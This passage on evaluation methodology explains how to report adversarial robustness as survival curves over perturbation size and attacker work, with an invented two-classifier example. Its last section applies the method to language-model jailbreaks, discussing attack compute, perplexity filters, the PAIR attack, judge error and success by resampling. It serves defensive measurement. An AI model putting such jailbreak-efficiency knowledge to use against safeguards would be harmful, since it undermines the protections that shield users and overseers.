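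A low quantile is often more useful than the median, because attackers may choose the easiest targets. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) criticizes standard robust accuracy for giving no information about those targets. Some targets can be much easier than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that the computation needed to jailbreak a single language model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harmful request.

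They also report the computation at which an attack reaches a 50% success rate, or infinity if it never does. This figure is an average over all prompts, including those the attack has not yet broken, so it can differ from the median of T. Suppose an attack breaks one of four prompts at step 1 and another at step 5, and every step takes the same computation. The median is 5 steps, but by then the attack has run for an average of (1 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 4 steps per prompt.

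Another summary is the restricted mean, the area under the survival curve up to the limit. It equals the average work until the attack succeeds or reaches the limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for episodes of up to 20 steps. Talokar and colleagues instead use the area above the curve, which they calculate by adding up the share of tasks broken after each strategy. With ten strategies, an agent that fails on half the tasks at the first strategy and never fails on the other half scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. An agent that fails on every task at the sixth strategy also scores 5, so the summary is useful alongside the curve but cannot replace it.

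### What to include

A reader needs nine pieces of information to interpret the curves:

| Field | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and winning condition | Which inputs, how many, what counts as a win, and how to treat initial errors | One run can produce several different success rates |
| Perturbation set | Norm, ε and pixel scale, or another rule | Nobody can check whether a new adversarial example refutes the claim |
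| Access | Weights, scores or only the predicted class | Readers may apply a black-box result to an attacker who has the weights |
| Unit of work | What one unit includes, and whether backward passes count | "1,000 queries" might mean 1,000 forward passes or 500 gradient evaluations |
| Preparation cost | Substitute models, design time and ready-made inputs | An attack that took months to develop appears to take seconds |
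| Attacks and versions | Names, software releases and settings | Readers may mistake a shortened attack for the full one |
| Largest work tried | The limit for each input | Readers cannot tell a robust classifier from a short test |
| Certified share | The share proved robust at each ε, and the method | Unbroken inputs look safe |
| Date | When the test took place | Readers cannot tell which later attacks it missed |

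Inputs that a classifier gets wrong before an attack cause confusion even in careful work. Dong and colleagues include them when calculating accuracy, but exclude them when calculating the success rate of an untargeted attack. If a classifier gets 90% of test inputs right before an attack and 45% after it, its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack's success rate is 50%, not 55%, because it is calculated only over the 90% that the classifier first got right.

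When a classifier or chatbot responds partly at random, the winning condition also has to specify how many tries must succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two criteria, one that counts an attack as successful if at least one of N tries works and one that requires all N to work. With ten tries, a prompt that works half the time would meet the first criterion 99.9% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time.

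An attack's settings can matter even when the attack is well known. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran AutoAttack without FAB and with its PGD attacks cut from 100 steps to 40, and reports accuracies about half a percentage point above those on RobustBench. Because the paper gives these settings, readers can allow for the difference.

When several attacks are used, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks the first of two images in 50 queries and the second in 5,000, while another attack does the reverse. Recording T = 50 for both images assumes that the attacker knows which attack to use on each image. An attacker who doesn't know can alternate between the two attacks and needs up to 100 queries per image. With k attacks, the share of inputs that survive w queries from each attack is therefore an upper bound on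 A(ε, k × w) and may be too low for A(ε, w).

Unequal limits can make a comparison meaningless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new jailbreak could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one was judged on a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time.

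The date matters because later attacks can only lower the estimate. If a defence's paper reported 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues advise authors to quote the 80%.

### Two classifiers with the same robust accuracy

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator tests two image classifiers, P and Q, with a black-box attack at three values of ε, and records the share of images still classified correctly after four amounts of work:

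| ε | Classifier | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | P | 84% | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 2/255 | Q | 88% | 86% | 77% | 70% |
| 4/255 | P | 76% | 68% | 65% | 64% |
| 4/255 | Q | 87% | 83% | 70% | 58% |
| 8/255 | P | 62% | 48% | 46% | 45% |
| 8/255 | Q | 86% | 80% | 60% | 45% |

The usual one-axis statement is the same for both: "45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 (ℓ∞)."

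A two-axis statement for P, to accompany the table, might be:

> We tested P on 1 December 2026 with 10,000 images. The attacker wins if P gives any wrong class, and the 10% of images that P misclassifies without an attack count as broken at zero queries. The attacker may change each colour value by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sees the class probabilities but not the weights. We measured work in queries, each one forward pass, up to 100,000 per image. We used random-search attack R, version 2.1, with default settings and no preparation. At ε = 8/255, P kept 62% accuracy after 100 queries, 48% after 1,000, 46% after 10,000 and 45% after 100,000. The median work to break was 700 queries. We certified 25% of images at this ε.

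The test conditions for Q are the same, so only the results differ:

> At ε = 8/255, Q kept 86% accuracy after 100 queries, 80% after 1,000, 60% after 10,000 and 45% after 100,000. The median work to break was 40,000 queries. We certified no images at this ε. Test conditions and initial errors were the same as for P.

Suppose an operator allows each account 1,000 queries and expects attackers to use changes of up to 8/255. An attacker with one account who wants a particular image misclassified would fail on 48% of images with P and 80% with Q, so the operator should choose Q. If the attacker instead used 100 queries on each of ten images, an average of 3.8 would be misclassified with P and 1.4 with Q, including one that either classifier would have got wrong without an attack.

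Q's advantage shrinks if attackers can open more accounts. With ten accounts for one image, the attacker fails on 46% of images against P and 60% against Q, and with a hundred accounts the attacker fails equally often against both. If an account costs $1, an attacker who can keep paying needs one account to break the median image against P and 40 against Q. Whether $40 deters the attacker depends on what a misclassified image is worth.

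Without a cap, P is the better choice. After 100,000 queries the classifiers are tied at 8/255, but P leads by 6 points at 4/255 and 8 points at 2/255. The last tenfold increase in work broke 15% of Q's images at 8/255 and only 1% of P's, so Q would probably fall behind there too in a longer run. An operator who needs a guarantee against any attack can rely only on the certified share, which is 25% for P and zero for Q.

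If the operator plans to publish the weights, neither set of figures is enough, because both describe attackers without access to the weights. The evaluator would have to repeat the test with white-box attacks.

The choice of Q under the cap also depends on attack R remaining the best one available. If someone finds a way to break half of Q's images in 500 queries, the operator will have to reconsider, though P's certificates would still hold.

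### Why one combined score loses the information

A single number computed from the table, such as ε × log w, can rank one classifier above another that is more accurate against a particular attacker. Suppose the evaluator measures ε in steps of 1/255, uses base-10 logarithms, and gives each classifier the highest score in the table at which it keeps at least 60% accuracy. P scores 4 × 5 = 20, from its 64% accuracy at 4/255 and 100,000 queries. Q scores 8 × 4 = 32, from its 60% accuracy at 8/255 and 10,000 queries. Q ranks higher, although P is more accurate against an attacker with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 100,000 queries.

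Any formula that produces a single score would have this problem. P is more accurate in some parts of the table and Q in others, but a single score can only show one as better overall or the two as equal.

Doubling ε also has the same effect on the product as squaring the number of queries w, since 2ε × log w = ε × log(w²). But attackers cannot trade queries for a larger perturbation, because the rules limit its size regardless of the number of queries.

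Even the ranking depends on the unit of work. When work is measured in queries, 100 queries at 8/255 and 10,000 queries at 4/255 both score 16. If the evaluator instead counts floating-point operations, at 10¹⁰ per query, the scores become 8 × 12 = 96 and 4 × 14 = 56.

*TRACE* (2026) proposes a combined score for jailbreaks. It divides the average work per request by the success rate to get the work per success, then divides that by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose an attack makes an average of 10 attempts per request against one model and succeeds on half the requests, while against another model it makes an average of 20 attempts and always succeeds. Both work out to 20 attempts per success. An attacker who wants as many successes as possible might not care about the difference, but a developer worried about one particularly dangerous request should.

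Averaging over one quantity loses less information if the evaluator reports a separate average for each of several fixed values of the other. Scionis and colleagues, for example, average over ε separately for each of their three query limits.

### Language models

Text has no natural ε-ball, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether two prompts ask for the same thing. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

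Boreiko and colleagues instead limit how unusual the text may be, using the word-pair filter mentioned earlier. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of text and used the counts to estimate how likely each token is to follow the one before. The perplexity of a passage is the geometric mean of the inverses of these probabilities, so rare pairs raise it. The attacker may submit a prompt if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. They chose this threshold so that 99.9% of such stretches in ordinary text would pass.

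The threshold γ replaces ε, since raising it only adds to the permitted prompts. The total number of floating-point operations replaces w, so an evaluator could plot survival S(γ, w) against w for each threshold.

Boreiko and colleagues give a few entries of such a table for Llama 2 7B, based on 50 requests. Without a filter, their strongest attack succeeded on 90% of requests. With the filter limiting which prompts it could use, it succeeded on 62%, and the median work was about 50% higher. With a stricter threshold, which would reject 5% of ordinary text, it succeeded on at most about 25%.

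Unlike ε, γ does not measure distance from an original prompt, and it can exclude ordinary writing. The filter rejected 0.3% of 300 English requests, 29% of their German translations, 69% of the Finnish ones, and none of the Chinese ones. A statement that uses this rule therefore has to name the language and the text the counts came from.

The work figures are also less exact than gradient counts for images. For their strongest attack, Boreiko and colleagues checked for success at ten evenly spaced points in each run, so they know T only to within about a tenth of the run. When the attack never succeeded on a request, they recorded the operations up to the last step, so those values are censored.

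Operation counts also depend on a model's size as well as its resistance to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested two models with PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests against both, but reaching a 50% success rate took 79.9 trillion operations per prompt on the 8-billion-parameter model and 44.8 trillion on the 4-billion-parameter model. Each response from the larger model takes more computation, so reporting the number of attempts too would help to show how much of the difference comes from size.

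Deciding what counts as success is harder than with images, where the referee can compare the answer with a label. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a response is harmful. Boreiko and colleagues compared six such judges with their own labels for 2,000 responses, and found that the judges missed between 6% and 52% of the real successes. Two of the judges were the same model with different instructions. One missed 6% of successes and wrongly flagged 10% of failures, while the other missed 42% and wrongly flagged 3%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the resulting bias as

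expected success rate = (share of successes detected) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. If an attack really succeeds half the time, the first judge would report about 52% and the second about 31%.

False alarms accumulate if the attack stops at the first response the judge flags as harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses, independently, and the model never produces a harmful one. The attack would still appear to break 34% of requests within 10 attempts and 87% within 50. S would no longer be an upper bound on A, so people need to check at least a sample of the recorded successes. Talokar and colleagues had annotators check 260 of their judge's decisions on whether an agent had completed a step of the attack, and found that 99% of its positive decisions were correct.

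A more accurate judge does not settle which responses should count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten requests in one test set that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one request and would be borderline for seven.

An attacker may also succeed by asking the same question again. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes responses highly random, and got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. The computation used to generate these responses counts toward w, even though the attacker did not search for a better prompt.

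Ready-made prompts take almost no work to try, so they fit the curve badly. If an evaluator starts with a collection of them, S drops sharply near w = 0, by an amount that depends on the collection. The evaluator can instead report the share of requests the collection breaks as a separate figure, then draw the curve by running the search from scratch on every request. The work of devising the collection belongs under preparation cost.
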